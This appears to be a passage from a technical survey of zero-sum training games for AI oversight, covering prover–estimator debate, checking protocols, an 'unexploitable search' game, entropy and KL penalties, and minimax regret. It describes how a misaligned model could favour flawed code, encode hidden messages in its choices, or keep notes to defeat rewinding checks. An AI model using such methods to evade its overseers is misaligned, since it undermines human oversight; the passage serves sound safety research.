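| Round 1 | 1/64 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Round 2 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Round 3 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Human check | 1 | 1/64 | Cannot be hidden |

The stake times the error is 1/64 in every row, so Bob loses 1/64 whether he starts telling the truth in some round or waits for the human to correct him. That loss is four times what he gained with the opening lie. His best reply to a truthful Alice is therefore to be truthful too, and she then receives 1/256.

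The completeness half of the main theorem assumes that the arguments are provable with probability at least 1 − γ over the questions, and stable with probability at least 1 − γ. Alice then has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average on at least a 1 − 2γ fraction of the questions, however much computing power Bob has.

The soundness half concerns an Alice who may lie. For each of her strategies, some Bob of limited size holds her average payoff to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. With the numbers above, an Alice who answers 60% of questions correctly gets at most 0.6/256, or about 0.0023, plus the margin.

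Soundness does not require stability, so false arguments fail whether or not they are stable, but instability reduces the reward for true ones. Suppose the rules still assume a stability of 4, but each of Alice's claims rests on a hundred subclaims that must all be true. Bob can then deny the main claim while being off by only 1/100 on each subclaim, 1/10,000 in the next round and 1/1,000,000 at the human check. Alice earns 1/1,000,000 instead of 1/256, although everything she said was true. The protocol is then of no use for that question, but it still does not reward a false answer.

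Developers can tell when the arguments are not good enough because the prover's average payoff stays well below 1/ρ^(d+1). This check works only if Bob, the estimator, plays close to his best, since a weak estimator would let a dishonest prover earn a high payoff.

### How close to equilibrium the players must be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine the two halves into a theorem about leader–follower equilibria with Alice as the leader. Alice has to lead because the proof constructs Bob's strategy from hers. The theorem uses an error parameter ε, which is separate from the ε in the definition of stability. It requires three quantities to be no larger than ε/ρ^(d+1):

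- how far the players are from equilibrium, which has to be strictly less than this;
- the share of questions on which the argument is not provable;
- the share on which it is not stable.

Alice then answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly.

With a stability ρ of 4, three rounds (d = 3) and an ε of 0.01, that means more than 95% correct. But ρ^(d+1) is 256, so play must be within 0.01/256, or about 0.00004, of equilibrium, in a game where the final human check alone is worth up to 1. At most one question in 25,600 may lack a provable argument, and at most one in 25,600 may lack a stable one.

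The 5% comes from adding up the possible losses. Let α be the distance from equilibrium and w the share of wrong answers.

1. By soundness, some Bob holds Alice to (1 − w)/256 + η. The Bob she actually faces is within α of his best reply, so she earns at most α more than that.
2. By completeness, a truthful strategy would earn her at least (1 − 2ε)/256 against any Bob.
3. Alice cannot gain more than α by switching to it, which gives w ≤ 2ε + 256η + 512α.

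With ε at 0.01 and both η and α at 0.01/256, the terms are 2%, 1% and 2%. If α were instead only 0.001, the last term alone would be 51%, and the theorem would allow more than half the answers to be wrong. Confirming by sampling that α is as small as 0.01/256 would also take a great many debates.

Ordinary recursive debate does worse than prover–estimator debate, even though the latter's tolerance may look impractically small. If Bob picks at random among twelve subclaims in each of three rounds, he reaches a single hidden flaw in one of every 1,728 debates on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows with ρ^d instead of q^d, which here is 64 instead of 1,728.

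### What the estimator has to compute

The soundness proof builds Bob's estimates by repeated correction. He starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. If Alice could carry out a test that distinguishes his estimates from the truth by at least a small amount δ on average, the procedure adjusts his estimates to remove the difference. After at most on the order of 2^q/δ² corrections, no such test is left, and Alice can no longer say in which direction he is wrong.

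However, nobody can run this procedure, because every correction uses the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training still has to find one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Researchers have tried to train language models on a version of the game.

The bound on Bob's size is proportional to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question, and each step may use Alice's strategy. The bound is exponential in q because Bob keeps a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of answers. The table below shows how the bound changes from a starting point of stability 4 and three rounds, with η set to ε/ρ^(d+1) as in the equilibrium theorem.

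| Change | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|
| Four subclaims per claim instead of three | 11 times larger |
| Twelve subclaims instead of three | About 540 million times larger |
| Half the error parameter ε | 4 times larger |
| Four rounds instead of three | 28 times larger |
| Stability of 2 instead of 4 | 256 times smaller |

These requirements conflict. An argument becomes more stable when many pieces of evidence support it, but each extra piece makes Bob's task about eight times harder. A designer can therefore use only a few subclaims per round.

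Writing out the full argument takes about q^d steps, while the bound on the protocol's computation grows with ρ^(2d). For deep arguments, the protocol is therefore guaranteed to save computation only if ρ² is less than q. The twelve studies with eight in favour do not meet this condition, because ρ² is 16 and q is 12. If all twelve agreed, ρ² would be 4 and the condition would hold. The protocol may need less computation than the bound, but nobody has shown that it does.

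### How much of the problem remains

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol on a forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Beth Barnes praised the technical work there but said it should not change many minds about obfuscated arguments. Barnes thought the paper's title was misleading and did not think the protocol solved the original physics examples. The original problem was to tell a certain kind of honest argument from a dishonest one. If the aim is only to avoid rewarding lies, a judge can ignore every argument that might be obfuscated.

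The authors largely accept this. In their post, they credit Barnes with discussing the need for stability earlier, and they leave open whether most questions have stable arguments. In the discussion, Irving agreed that the field needs experiments with human debaters and datasets designed to provoke the problem, because later studies had been too weak to detect it. In the 2026 version, they kept the title but wrote in the abstract that the protocol mitigates the problem.

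Barnes is right that difficult honest arguments still lose. But the theorem goes further than ignoring suspicious arguments, because nobody has to decide which ones are suspicious. A designer can run the game without knowing which questions have stable arguments and, if the estimator is good enough, will find out from the prover's payoff.

One hope is to divide the work between formal proof checking and debate. Mathematical proofs are unstable because they depend on every step, but a computer can check them if they are written in a formal language such as Lean. Debaters could then use prover–estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of imperfect evidence. Even there, a human judge may not be able to tell whether three pieces of evidence are independent or all come from the same mistake.

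The forum discussion also raised the condition that Bob has to know what Alice knows. The theorem builds this in by letting him call on her strategy, and Irving suggested achieving it in practice by using similar models and letting Bob see Alice's reasoning. If Alice is much stronger, she may be able to hide a flaw from him.

The human judge also has to be consistent. A commenter imagined a judge who always rates unpleasant claims as unlikely. Alice could choose subclaims on which this judge's opinions conflict, and Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. Irving replied that systematic errors can make the result unsafe before the debate starts, and that protocols can guard against only some kinds of these errors.

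### Checking one model without an opponent

Training two debaters against each other may fail to make either honest. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, therefore ask whether a judge can check a single untrusted model.

This is impossible in general when the task depends on human judgement. If the result turns on every one of a million human answers, a checker has to look at them all. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is robust, meaning that the result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong. One of their protocols works as follows:

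1. The model carries out the task and records every question that it needs a human to answer, together with the answer.
2. It sends the checker a hash of the record, a short code that makes it infeasible to change the record afterwards.
3. It proves by a standard cryptographic method that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result.
4. The checker opens a few entries at random and puts those questions to a human.

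If the result stays correct when up to 1% of the answers are wrong, a false result means more than 1% of the record is wrong. The chance that all 200 of the protocol's checks miss the wrong entries is then less than 14%. With 1,000 checks, it is about 0.004%. The number of checks needed does not depend on the length of the record.

Robustness resembles stability, but a computation that is not robust may let a false result through in this protocol, whereas an unstable argument in prover–estimator debate makes a truthful prover lose. The model might need to change only one entry out of a million to get a false result accepted, so a designer has to establish robustness beforehand. Chen and colleagues suggest creating it by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, but they leave open which realistic tasks qualify. The checker must also have a description of the computation,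 so the method does not cover tasks that people don't know how to do.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, replace the cryptography with rewinding, which requires the checker to control the machine. After the model has computed its record, the checker saves the model's state, asks one question, restores the saved state and asks the next. The model cannot adapt an answer to the other questions because it has no memory of them. This fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the checker does not reset.

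The tests used computations that made up to 67 million calls to the digit judge from the 2018 debate experiment. The checker needed a median of about 76 calls, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. At the largest size, checking took an eighth of the time needed to repeat the computation, excluding a one-time preparation. But 76 random checks can be that reliable only if roughly 30% of the answers must be wrong to produce a false result. In many real tasks, far fewer wrong answers may be enough.

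### When the judge can run the opponent

The second debater is sometimes unnecessary. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, prove that if a debate has an efficient honest opponent, the judge can run that opponent itself and question the prover alone. This protocol catches false claims just as reliably as the debate. A separate opponent reduces the judge's work, because without one the judge's running time and questions to the human include the opponent's.

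This applies to a designer only if the honest opponent is a known program that beats every dishonest prover. Doubly-efficient debate has such a program, which goes through the argument step by step. In prover–estimator debate, the theorem gives a different Bob for each Alice, so the result does not carry over directly. When no one can write down the opponent, designers can search for it by training a second model against the first.

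Chiesa and colleagues use the result to show that debate cannot in general keep evidence private. Suppose an AI system uses an employee's medical records to assess their fitness for a job, and the employer wants to check the conclusion without seeing the records. If both debaters have the records, a dishonest one can pass them to the judge. If only the prover has them, then for some tasks any reliable debate still gives the opponent and the judge enough information to recover the confidential data or find other data that would pass the same check.

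Their alternative is to have whoever supplies the answers, such as a physician or a laboratory, sign each one digitally. The model can then prove that it holds signed answers supporting its conclusion without revealing them. The checker has to trust the signer, but the method doesn't require an honest opponent or a robust computation. The signer still has to answer every question that arises in the computation and sign each answer, so the method reduces the checker's work but not the signer's.

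## Setting the payoff so that a model must choose at random among good answers

Tasks often have many right answers, and a payoff that scores them all equally leaves the choice to the model. A misaligned model that writes hundreds of programs could make them all work and still always pick the version that helps a later attack. In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving call this the exploitable search problem and propose a zero-sum game to solve it. They intend it for tasks where one bad answer does little damage but a consistent pattern of them could do a lot.

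Some apparent cases are failures of scoring. One of the post's examples is a model that gives sound research advice but never mentions what the researchers have overlooked. A commenter pointed out that an answer mentioning the oversight would win a side-by-side comparison if the judge could recognise it. The reply was that this still leaves cases where a convincing explanation of the problem is too hard to find, and cases where the harm builds up over many steps that each look fine.

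### Hidden aims and hidden messages

Let R(x, y) be the visible reward, between 0 and 1, for giving answer y to request x. The best possible answer is usually too hard to find, so Pfau and Irving compare models with one whose average reward is close to the best achievable. A solution has to keep the average reward within a small amount of that model's while blocking one of two things:

- **A hidden objective.** The model chooses among good answers to raise a second, secret reward.
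- **A hidden message.** The model holds some extra bits z, unrelated to the request, and encodes them in its choice of y. The measure is the channel capacity from z to y, meaning the most information per answer that a reader who knows the code could recover.

Hidden objectives matter more for safety, but the problem of messages is easier to state because it doesn't involve an unknown reward. Pfau and Irving suggest that blocking messages would roughly block hidden objectives too. That is plausible if the model gets its aim from the extra bits. But a model with one fixed aim, which always picks the flawed version, sends no message, so a test that looks only for messages would miss it.

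### The game move by move

Alice answers requests, and Bob tries to anticipate her.

1. Bob sees the request and chooses a classifier, a rule that flags some possible answers as "evil". He keeps it secret from Alice.
2. Alice gives an answer.
3. If the classifier does not flag her answer, she wins.
4. If the classifier flags it, Bob has to produce an answer that scores about as well and that his classifier does not flag. He wins if he can, and otherwise Alice wins.

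"Evil" is only a label here, since nobody checks whether the flagged answers are harmful. Step 4 stops Bob from flagging everything. A flag counts against Alice only if she could have avoided it without giving a worse answer.

In the simplest case, Alice must give one of N answers that all earn full reward, and each classifier flags exactly one answer. Bob can catch Alice one time in N, whatever she does, by flagging an answer uniformly at random, and Alice can hold him to that rate by choosing her answer the same way. So Bob wins one time in N at equilibrium. Alice has no other equilibrium strategy, because if she gave any answer more often than one time in N, Bob could win more often by flagging it every time, and he would always win if she never varied her answer.

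The published rules do not limit Bob to one flag, and he does better to flag all but one of the good answers and keep the last for his own reply. Both players still choose uniformly, but Bob now wins with probability (N − 1)/N, because Alice wins only if she gives the unflagged answer. The proof sketched in the post fits this version. The one-flag version is easier to follow, but it needs a separate rule that Alice's answer must score well. Without that rule, she could always win by giving nonsense that Bob had not flagged.

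### Eight programs, four of them flawed

Suppose eight programs earn full reward, and four of them share a security flaw that the scorer cannot detect. After ordinary training, Alice could always choose a flawed one. Or she could number the programs and use each choice to send three bits to anyone who knew the numbering. The table shows what happens when Bob flags one program at a time and plays his best response.

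| How Alice chooses | Programs with the flaw | Hidden bits per program | Bob's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same flawed program | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| At random among the four flawed programs | 100% | 0 | 25% |
| At random among all eight | 50% | 0 | 12.5% |
| By three random secret bits, which Bob sees | 50% | 3 | 100% |
| By three random secret bits, which Bob does not see | 50% | 3 | 12.5% |
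| At random among the four sound programs | 0% | 0 | 25% |

At equilibrium, Alice chooses at random among all eight, so the flaw appears half the time and her choice carries no message. An attack that needs ten programs that all contain the flaw succeeds one time in 1,024.

This result requires Bob to see everything that Alice's choice could depend on. If she bases her choices on an encrypted message that looks random to him, they look uniform and he cannot punish them. Bob must also see her earlier answers. Otherwise, Alice could toss one coin to decide whether to put the flaw in all ten programs or in none. Each program on its own would contain the flaw half the time, but the attack would also succeed half the time. If Bob had seen the first program, he could tell whether the other nine would have the flaw.

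The game does not prevent one-off harm. If a single flawed program is enough for a disaster, an Alice who plays the equilibrium strategy has a 50% chance of causing one with her first program and will almost certainly cause one within her first ten.

Even the figure of one half depends on how common the flaws are. Pfau and Irving assume that every bad answer has a good one near it with a similar visible reward, such as the same program with its flaws removed. They infer that at least half of Alice's answers are good at equilibrium, but this follows only if each bad answer has its own good partner. If a program has ten places where a flaw could go unnoticed, there are 1,024 versions, and removing the flaws from any of them gives the same clean program. A uniform choice among the versions includes each flaw half the time, but gives the clean program only one time in 1,024.

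### When play is only close to equilibrium

Trained models reach equilibrium only approximately, so it matters how much Bob gains when Alice departs from it. Suppose a million programs earn full reward and half contain the flaw. The table gives Bob's winning rate at equilibrium and how much it rises if he exploits each of two kinds of departure by Alice.

| What Bob may flag | Wins at equilibrium | Gain if Alice always gives one flawed program | Gain if Alice picks at random among the flawed half |
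|---|---|---|---|
| Any one program | 1 in a million | Almost 100 points | 0.0001 points |
| All but one program | All but 1 in a million | 0.0001 points | 0.0001 points |
| The flawed half or the sound half | 50% | 50 points | 50 points |

If Bob flags all but one program, he wins almost every time even when Alice is unpredictable, so she loses very little by being completely predictable. An approximate equilibrium would then guarantee nothing useful. Flagging only one program punishes exact repetition but does not deter an Alice who varies her programs while always including the flaw. Only a classifier that picks out the flaw gives training a strong signal against it.

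*Unexploitable search* therefore proposes limiting Bob to classifiers expressed as short prompts. His classifier flags an answer if a base model, one trained only to predict text, gives it a lower probability with the prompt than without it. A short prompt can describe "uses only well-known libraries", but not an arbitrary renaming of all the variables, so Bob should focus on meaningful differences. Pfau and Irving expect training to converge exponentially faster than with an entropy bonus on individual tokens if every safety-relevant property can be described by a prompt whose length grows only logarithmically with the answer's length.

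The restriction also means that harmful answers have to differ from harmless ones in a way that a short prompt can express. Bob also has to play to win. If he shares Alice's hidden aim, he may avoid the classifiers that would expose it, even though he would win less often.

### Random hashes and entropy bonuses

A standard way to force a random choice in computer science is to pick a random hash function, which turns any answer into a string of k bits, and accept only answers whose hash is all zeros. Each good answer is then accepted with probability 1 in 2^k. With eight good programs and a three-bit hash, one program is accepted on average, and which one depends on the hash rather than on Alice's choice. The designer can raise k until the reward drops, and the value of k at that point gives a rough estimate of how many good answers there were.

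Alice needs about 2^k attempts to find an answer that passes. A model could hide information across hundreds of lines of code through spacing, comments and variable names, so k might have to be in the thousands. Even k = 1,000 would require about 10³⁰¹ attempts.

Another option is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over many outputs. GFlowNets, a related family of methods, train a model to give each answer with a probability proportional to its reward. If training reached the exact optimum, equally good answers would be equally likely, so the model couldn't favour some of them to serve a hidden aim. Pfau and Irving doubt that training can reach that optimum, and short of it a model can raise its entropy in ways that don't improve safety. For example, if a program has 100 variables, each with eight possible names, the names provide 300 bits of entropy, while the choice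 between a flawed and a sound program provides one. A model that always included the flaw could still collect 300/301 of the bonus.

### The adversary hidden in an entropy bonus

Adding an entropy bonus is equivalent to setting up a zero-sum game. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) describes a "policy player" that chooses actions and a "reward player" that chooses the reward function from a limited set. Random play helps for the same reason as in rock, paper, scissors, where an opponent can beat anyone who always shows rock. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that a policy's reward plus its entropy bonus equals the lowest average reward that such a reward player can force on it.

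Their version had some strange consequences. With a finite set of actions, the worst the adversary could do was raise every reward, by less for the actions the policy used most. The original reward was not among the adversary's options, and a stronger bonus could appear to make a policy less robust. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, traced this to measuring entropy on its own and replaced it with a KL penalty relative to a reference policy. If the reference chooses uniformly among N answers, Alice gives answer y with probability π(y), and the penalty has strength α, the result reads:

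**average of R − α × average of log(N × π(y)) = lowest average reward the adversary can force**

The adversary may cut the reward of each answer by some amount c (a negative c raises the reward), as long as e^(c/α) averages at most 1 over the N answers. With eight answers and an α of 0.1, cutting one answer's reward by 0.1 means raising the other seven by at least 0.028 each. This does not hurt Alice if she chooses uniformly among the eight, because the rises add up to at least about 0.197, which is more than the cut. The adversary can lower her reward from 1 to about 0.79 if she always gives the same answer, but only to about 0.93 if she picks at random among the four flawed programs.

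Brekelmans and colleagues also show that the adversary's changes usually leave an optimal policy indifferent among its actions, just as the equilibrium checker leaves the hider indifferent between A and B. So the entropy bonus and Pfau and Irving's game have the same optimum when all the good answers earn the same reward. But the adversary behind an entropy bonus treats every string of text as a separate action, while Bob can use his prompts to single out groups of programs by what they do.

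Entropy works better when the actions themselves matter. In a simulated task where a robot had to put a peg in a hole, Eysenbach and Levine found that a policy trained with an entropy bonus used many routes. It still succeeded when an adversary moved the hole by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, whereas a policy trained without the bonus failed. Taking a different route changes how the robot behaves, but renaming a program's variables doesn't change what the program does.

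### Does the game encourage harm?

The most serious objection in the post's comments is that Bob can invert his classifiers. If he can flag programs with the flaw, he can also flag programs without it, and he will do so whenever Alice avoids the flaw too reliably. In the eight-program game, Alice loses 25% of the time if she uses only the sound programs, twice as often as if she uses all eight. Training would therefore teach a well-behaved model to include the flaw half the time. The commenter saw no way to get from "evil half the time" to "evil almost never" and thought this defeated the proposal.

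A defender of the game replied that most of the properties Bob could flag have nothing to do with safety. Against a well-behaved Alice, he would mostly use classifiers such as "draws on this particular paper", which would only make her vary her answers. Against an Alice with a hidden aim, he would flag the answers that serve it. Since one answer can rarely serve many harmful aims without visibly losing quality, she would have to vary her aim from answer to answer.

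The defender also distinguished three things a designer might want. The weakest is variety, meaning that Alice's answers cover nearly everything reasonable. A stronger aim is that her harmful choices don't all serve the same purpose, even if some harm is always present. The strongest is that harm of any kind is rare. The defender thought the game could plausibly achieve the first two, but doubted that it could make harms such as security holes in code rare.

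This concedes the objection for one-off harm. A designer could ban inverted classifiers, but would then need a way to detect harm. A designer who can detect harm can penalise it directly, as the commenter recommended, without a game.

### Staying close to human answers

The commenter's preferred alternative was a KL penalty towards what a careful human would write. Humans take over partly finished answers and continue them as well and as safely as they can. A second model learns to imitate these continuations, and training penalises the main model for departing from them. This discourages choices that would be odd for a human, whereas randomising treats all good answers alike.

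A KL penalty leaves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers as they were in the reference. In the example of the eight programs, if careful humans include the flaw 1% of the time, the best policy under the penalty also includes it 1% of the time, instead of 50%. An attack that needs ten independently flawed programs then succeeds one time in 10²⁰. The KL penalty for always including the flaw is also larger. It is log 100 (about 4.6) times the penalty's strength, compared with log 2 (about 0.69) times when the reference is uniform.

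The defender replied that this ties the model to human ability and needs new human work during training, neither of which suits AI systems that do research at or beyond a human level. The defender allowed that the method might be better if capable human labour were cheap. The commenter did not want to use an ordinary base model as the reference instead, because it might be much less capable than a human or have hidden aims of its own.

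*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem. An imitator that is unsure what a human would do in an unfamiliar situation has to give some probability to actions the human would never take, and a capable model can exploit those actions while staying close to the imitator. The paper proposes an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which again requires human time.

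### Can language models randomise?

Both players in Pfau and Irving's game have to choose unpredictably, and language models do this badly when a prompt merely asks for it. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose between two letters with given probabilities. The instructions named one letter, gave its probability, and called the second "the other letter". Three of the models, told to choose evenly and answer immediately, picked the named letter in 66.5% to 81% of replies. With unequal probabilities and time to reason, all six nearly always picked the more likely letter. When shown their own earlier choices, five of the models came close to an even split, but they did so by switching letters 80% to 99% of the time, so an opponent who had seen the last choice could usually have guessed the next.

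A tool that supplied random numbers reduced the average error from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less. But when the models had to work out how to play a game that requires randomising, an opponent could still exploit four of the six, earning about 4% to 14% more than at equilibrium. The tool is also harder to use for choosing programs than for choosing letters, because the model must first list the candidates. A misaligned model could list only flawed ones.

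Foster did not train the models in the game, and training might improve their mixing. The experiments do show that a careless test could mistake a predictable model for a random one. In one version of the game, a model chose whichever option came first in all 1,440 of its replies, yet each option's overall share was exactly 50% because Foster swapped the order in half the prompts. Similarly, a flaw that appears in half of all programs may still depend entirely on the request, so a tester has to ask for many answers to the same request.

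No test of Pfau and Irving's game appears to have been published. AISI's research agenda *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists a simple benchmark for exploitable search among the questions with no known prior work, along with tests of entropy bonuses, KL penalties, GFlowNets and "diversity games".

The discussion of *Unexploitable search* proposes a test in which researchers train a model to imitate code with security holes, then train it on the game and see whether the rate of holes returns to normal. They should also run the same game training on a model that already writes sound code, because if the objection about inverted classifiers is right, the game will make that model's code worse.

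## Setting the payoff as regret across environments or as wins in human comparisons

A model can behave well in training and still fail in a situation that training rarely included. One zero-sum design addresses this by having a second learner choose the training situations. Another is for tasks where people can say which of two answers they prefer but cannot reliably score either one.

### Why the lowest score makes a poor payoff

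Suppose one learner builds mazes and another, the solver, has to find the cheese in them. If the game is zero-sum, with the solver receiving its score and the builder the negative of that score, the builder does best by walling off the cheese. Every policy then scores zero, so the solver learns nothing.

Environment regret is the best score any policy could get in an environment minus the solver's score there. In a maze whose goal is walled off, both scores are zero, so a builder whose payoff is the solver's regret gains nothing by making one. The solver can still lower its regret in a given maze only by raising its score, so using regret as the payoff changes only which mazes the builder is rewarded for making.

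Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, illustrate the difference with two policies:

| Score | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Policy B | 100 | −1 | 1 |

Judged by its lowest score, the useless policy A wins, because 0 is more than −1. Judged by largest regret, policy B wins easily.

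Average scores can mislead too. In another example from Dennis and colleagues, one policy scores 75 in all five environments, while each of five specialists scores 0 in a different environment and 100 in the other four. If 75 counts as success, the first policy never fails, but the specialists have the higher average, 80. The first policy's largest regret is 25 and each specialist's is 100. They prove that minimising the largest regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, as long as such a policy exists and the range of scores within successes, and within failures, is smaller than the gap between the two groups.

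The proof assumes that a policy either succeeds or fails in a given environment, so it does not cover policies that randomise. A policy that picks one of the five specialists at random averages 80 everywhere. Its regret is 20, which is lower than that of the policy that never fails, but it fails one time in five. A designer can reduce this problem by giving all successes similar scores, because the failure rate can be no higher than the spread of scores within a class divided by the gap between the classes. That limit is 25/75, or one third, in this example, but it would be about 1% if every success scored between 99 and 100.

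### PAIRED and its third agent

Designers rarely know the best possible score in an environment, so Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates it with a third learner, the "antagonist". An adversary builds environments, and the antagonist tries to solve them alongside the "protagonist", the learner that the designer wants to train.

1. The adversary builds an environment.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
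3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. The adversary and the antagonist both try to raise this number, and the protagonist tries to lower it.

The antagonist is therefore on the adversary's side. The pair gains nothing from an impossible maze, because the antagonist fails in it too. If quick solutions score higher than slow ones, the pair does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist cannot yet solve, so the mazes become harder as the protagonist improves.

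Although PAIRED has three learners, Dennis and colleagues recover the two-player guarantees by assuming that the adversary and the antagonist coordinate perfectly and so act as one player. The protagonist's equilibrium strategy then minimises the largest regret. Without that assumption, equilibrium implies only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs badly. Suppose neither the protagonist nor the antagonist can swim. The antagonist gains nothing by learning to swim if the adversary never builds lakes, and the adversary gains nothing by building lakes if the antagonist cannot swim. The estimated regret is zero, even though the protagonist would fail in an environment with a lake.

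In the main experiment, the adversary placed up to 50 blocks in a small grid. Dennis and colleagues then tested the protagonists on harder mazes drawn by hand. Protagonists trained with PAIRED solved one maze in 40% of attempts and another in 18%. Those trained against an adversary that minimised their score solved the same mazes in 10% and 0% of attempts, and those trained on random grids never solved either. Two variants of PAIRED in which the adversary and antagonist could not coordinate also did worse than the original.

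Dennis and colleagues also tried training the protagonist and the antagonist on their own scores, with only the adversary using regret. The protagonist then solved longer mazes during training, perhaps because regret is a noisy signal. Using separate scores does not change any learner's best response, but the payoffs no longer sum to zero, and a far-sighted protagonist could exploit this. Suppose the protagonist scores 5 in a maze where 10 is possible, and no other maze offers more than 1. If it masters that maze, the adversary will move on to others, so the protagonist does better by continuing to score 5. If its payoff were the negative of its regret, it would lose 5 points each time it did this.

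### One level in a thousand

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies the same payoff to goal misgeneralisation, a safety problem in which a policy stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner may learn the proxy goal of going to the corner instead of going to the cheese.

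Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 1 point, and the cheese is away from the corner in one level (a maze) in a thousand. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses only 0.001 points on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average score could still produce this mouse. But an adversary that picks the levels can choose the unusual one every time, and the mouse's regret there is 1 point. To get within 0.01 of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the mouse has to reach the cheese in that level at least 99% of the time.

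Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of each half of this argument. If training gets within ε of the best average score, and levels that separate the two goals make up no more than ε of training, then the result may be a policy that fully pursues the proxy after deployment. By contrast, any policy within ε of the smallest worst-case regret scores within ε of the best possible on every mix of levels. The second proof is short:

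1. A policy that can see which level it is in could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest worst-case regret is zero.
2. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each level.
3. Its average regret over any mix of levels is therefore also at most ε.

If the adversary is also imperfect and falls short of the largest regret by δ, the bound becomes ε + δ.

The first step fails when the policy cannot see everything. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two doors and the mouse has one try. It can only guess, so its regret is ½ at best. The adversary can always choose this level and get ½, so the mouse can have regret of up to ½ in every other level without raising its worst-case regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement that keeps reducing regret in the other levels after the worst case can't be reduced further.

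### When the adversary cannot find the level

They tested the idea in three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was in the corner. In another, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the proxy was to go to the dish. In the third, the mouse needed keys to open chests, and the proxy was to collect keys for their own sake. They varied the share of separating levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

Training on random levels produced the proxy goal in the corner and key worlds until separating levels made up about 10% of training. In the dish world, about 1% was enough to prevent it. PLR, a simple regret-based adversary, stored the random levels with the highest regret and replayed them. ACCEL, a stronger one, also made edited copies. In the corner world, all the regret-based adversaries prevented the proxy goal at 1%. ACCEL with exact regret values prevented it in all three worlds at every share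 tested above zero.

An adversary that instead minimised the score did badly, as theory predicts. In most runs in the corner world, about 80% of its stored levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary random levels. Policies trained this way did poorly even on ordinary levels.

The regret-based adversaries failed in two ways. First, they never encountered a separating level. PLR can only replay levels that random sampling has already produced, and the edits in the main version of ACCEL never moved the cheese out of the corner. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented the agent from learning the proxy goal, even though the random levels included no separating ones. A designer should therefore let the adversary vary everything that might vary after deployment, including features that seem irrelevant.

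The second failure came from estimating regret. Without exact values, the adversary treated the highest score achieved in a level as the best possible score. In the key world, high scores were unlikely to occur by chance in the separating levels, so the adversary underestimated the regret in those levels and neglected them. ACCEL then did worse than training on random levels.

Both failures are easy to miss because the reported regret is low, just as it would be for a policy with the right goal. To tell them apart, a designer can solve a sample of levels by another method and compare the true best scores with the estimates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could do this with a path-finding algorithm, but most real tasks have no comparable algorithm.

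### Two policies competing for a judge's preference

The standard way to train a language model on human judgements, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also needs a score. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer y a score r(y) so that the chance of a person preferring y to y′ is close to e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(y′)). The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores.

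Scores cannot represent a cycle of preferences, since if A scores more than B and B more than C, then A scores more than C. But as *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) points out, a group's preferences can form a cycle even when no member's do. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three people. Ana ranks the colours red, blue, green; Bob ranks them green, red, blue; and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red.

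In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train on the comparisons directly instead of using the score. A preference model takes two answers and predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first. Two policies each write an answer, and each policy's payoff is the probability that its answer wins. The game is constant-sum, and the intended policy is the equilibrium policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time.

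Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. The table shows how often the row's answer wins:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 50% |

Suppose a policy gives the three answers with probabilities a, b and c. A rival that always answers A wins with probability 0.5a + 0.6b + 0.4c, which equals 0.5 + 0.1(b − c) because the probabilities add to one. A rival that always answers B wins with probability 0.5 + 0.1(c − a), and one that always answers C wins with probability 0.5 + 0.1(a − b). At the minimax equilibrium, none of these can exceed one half, so b ≤ c, c ≤ a and a ≤ b. The three probabilities must therefore be equal, and the policy gives each answer a third of the time. A policy that always answered A would lose 60% of the time to a rival that always answered C.

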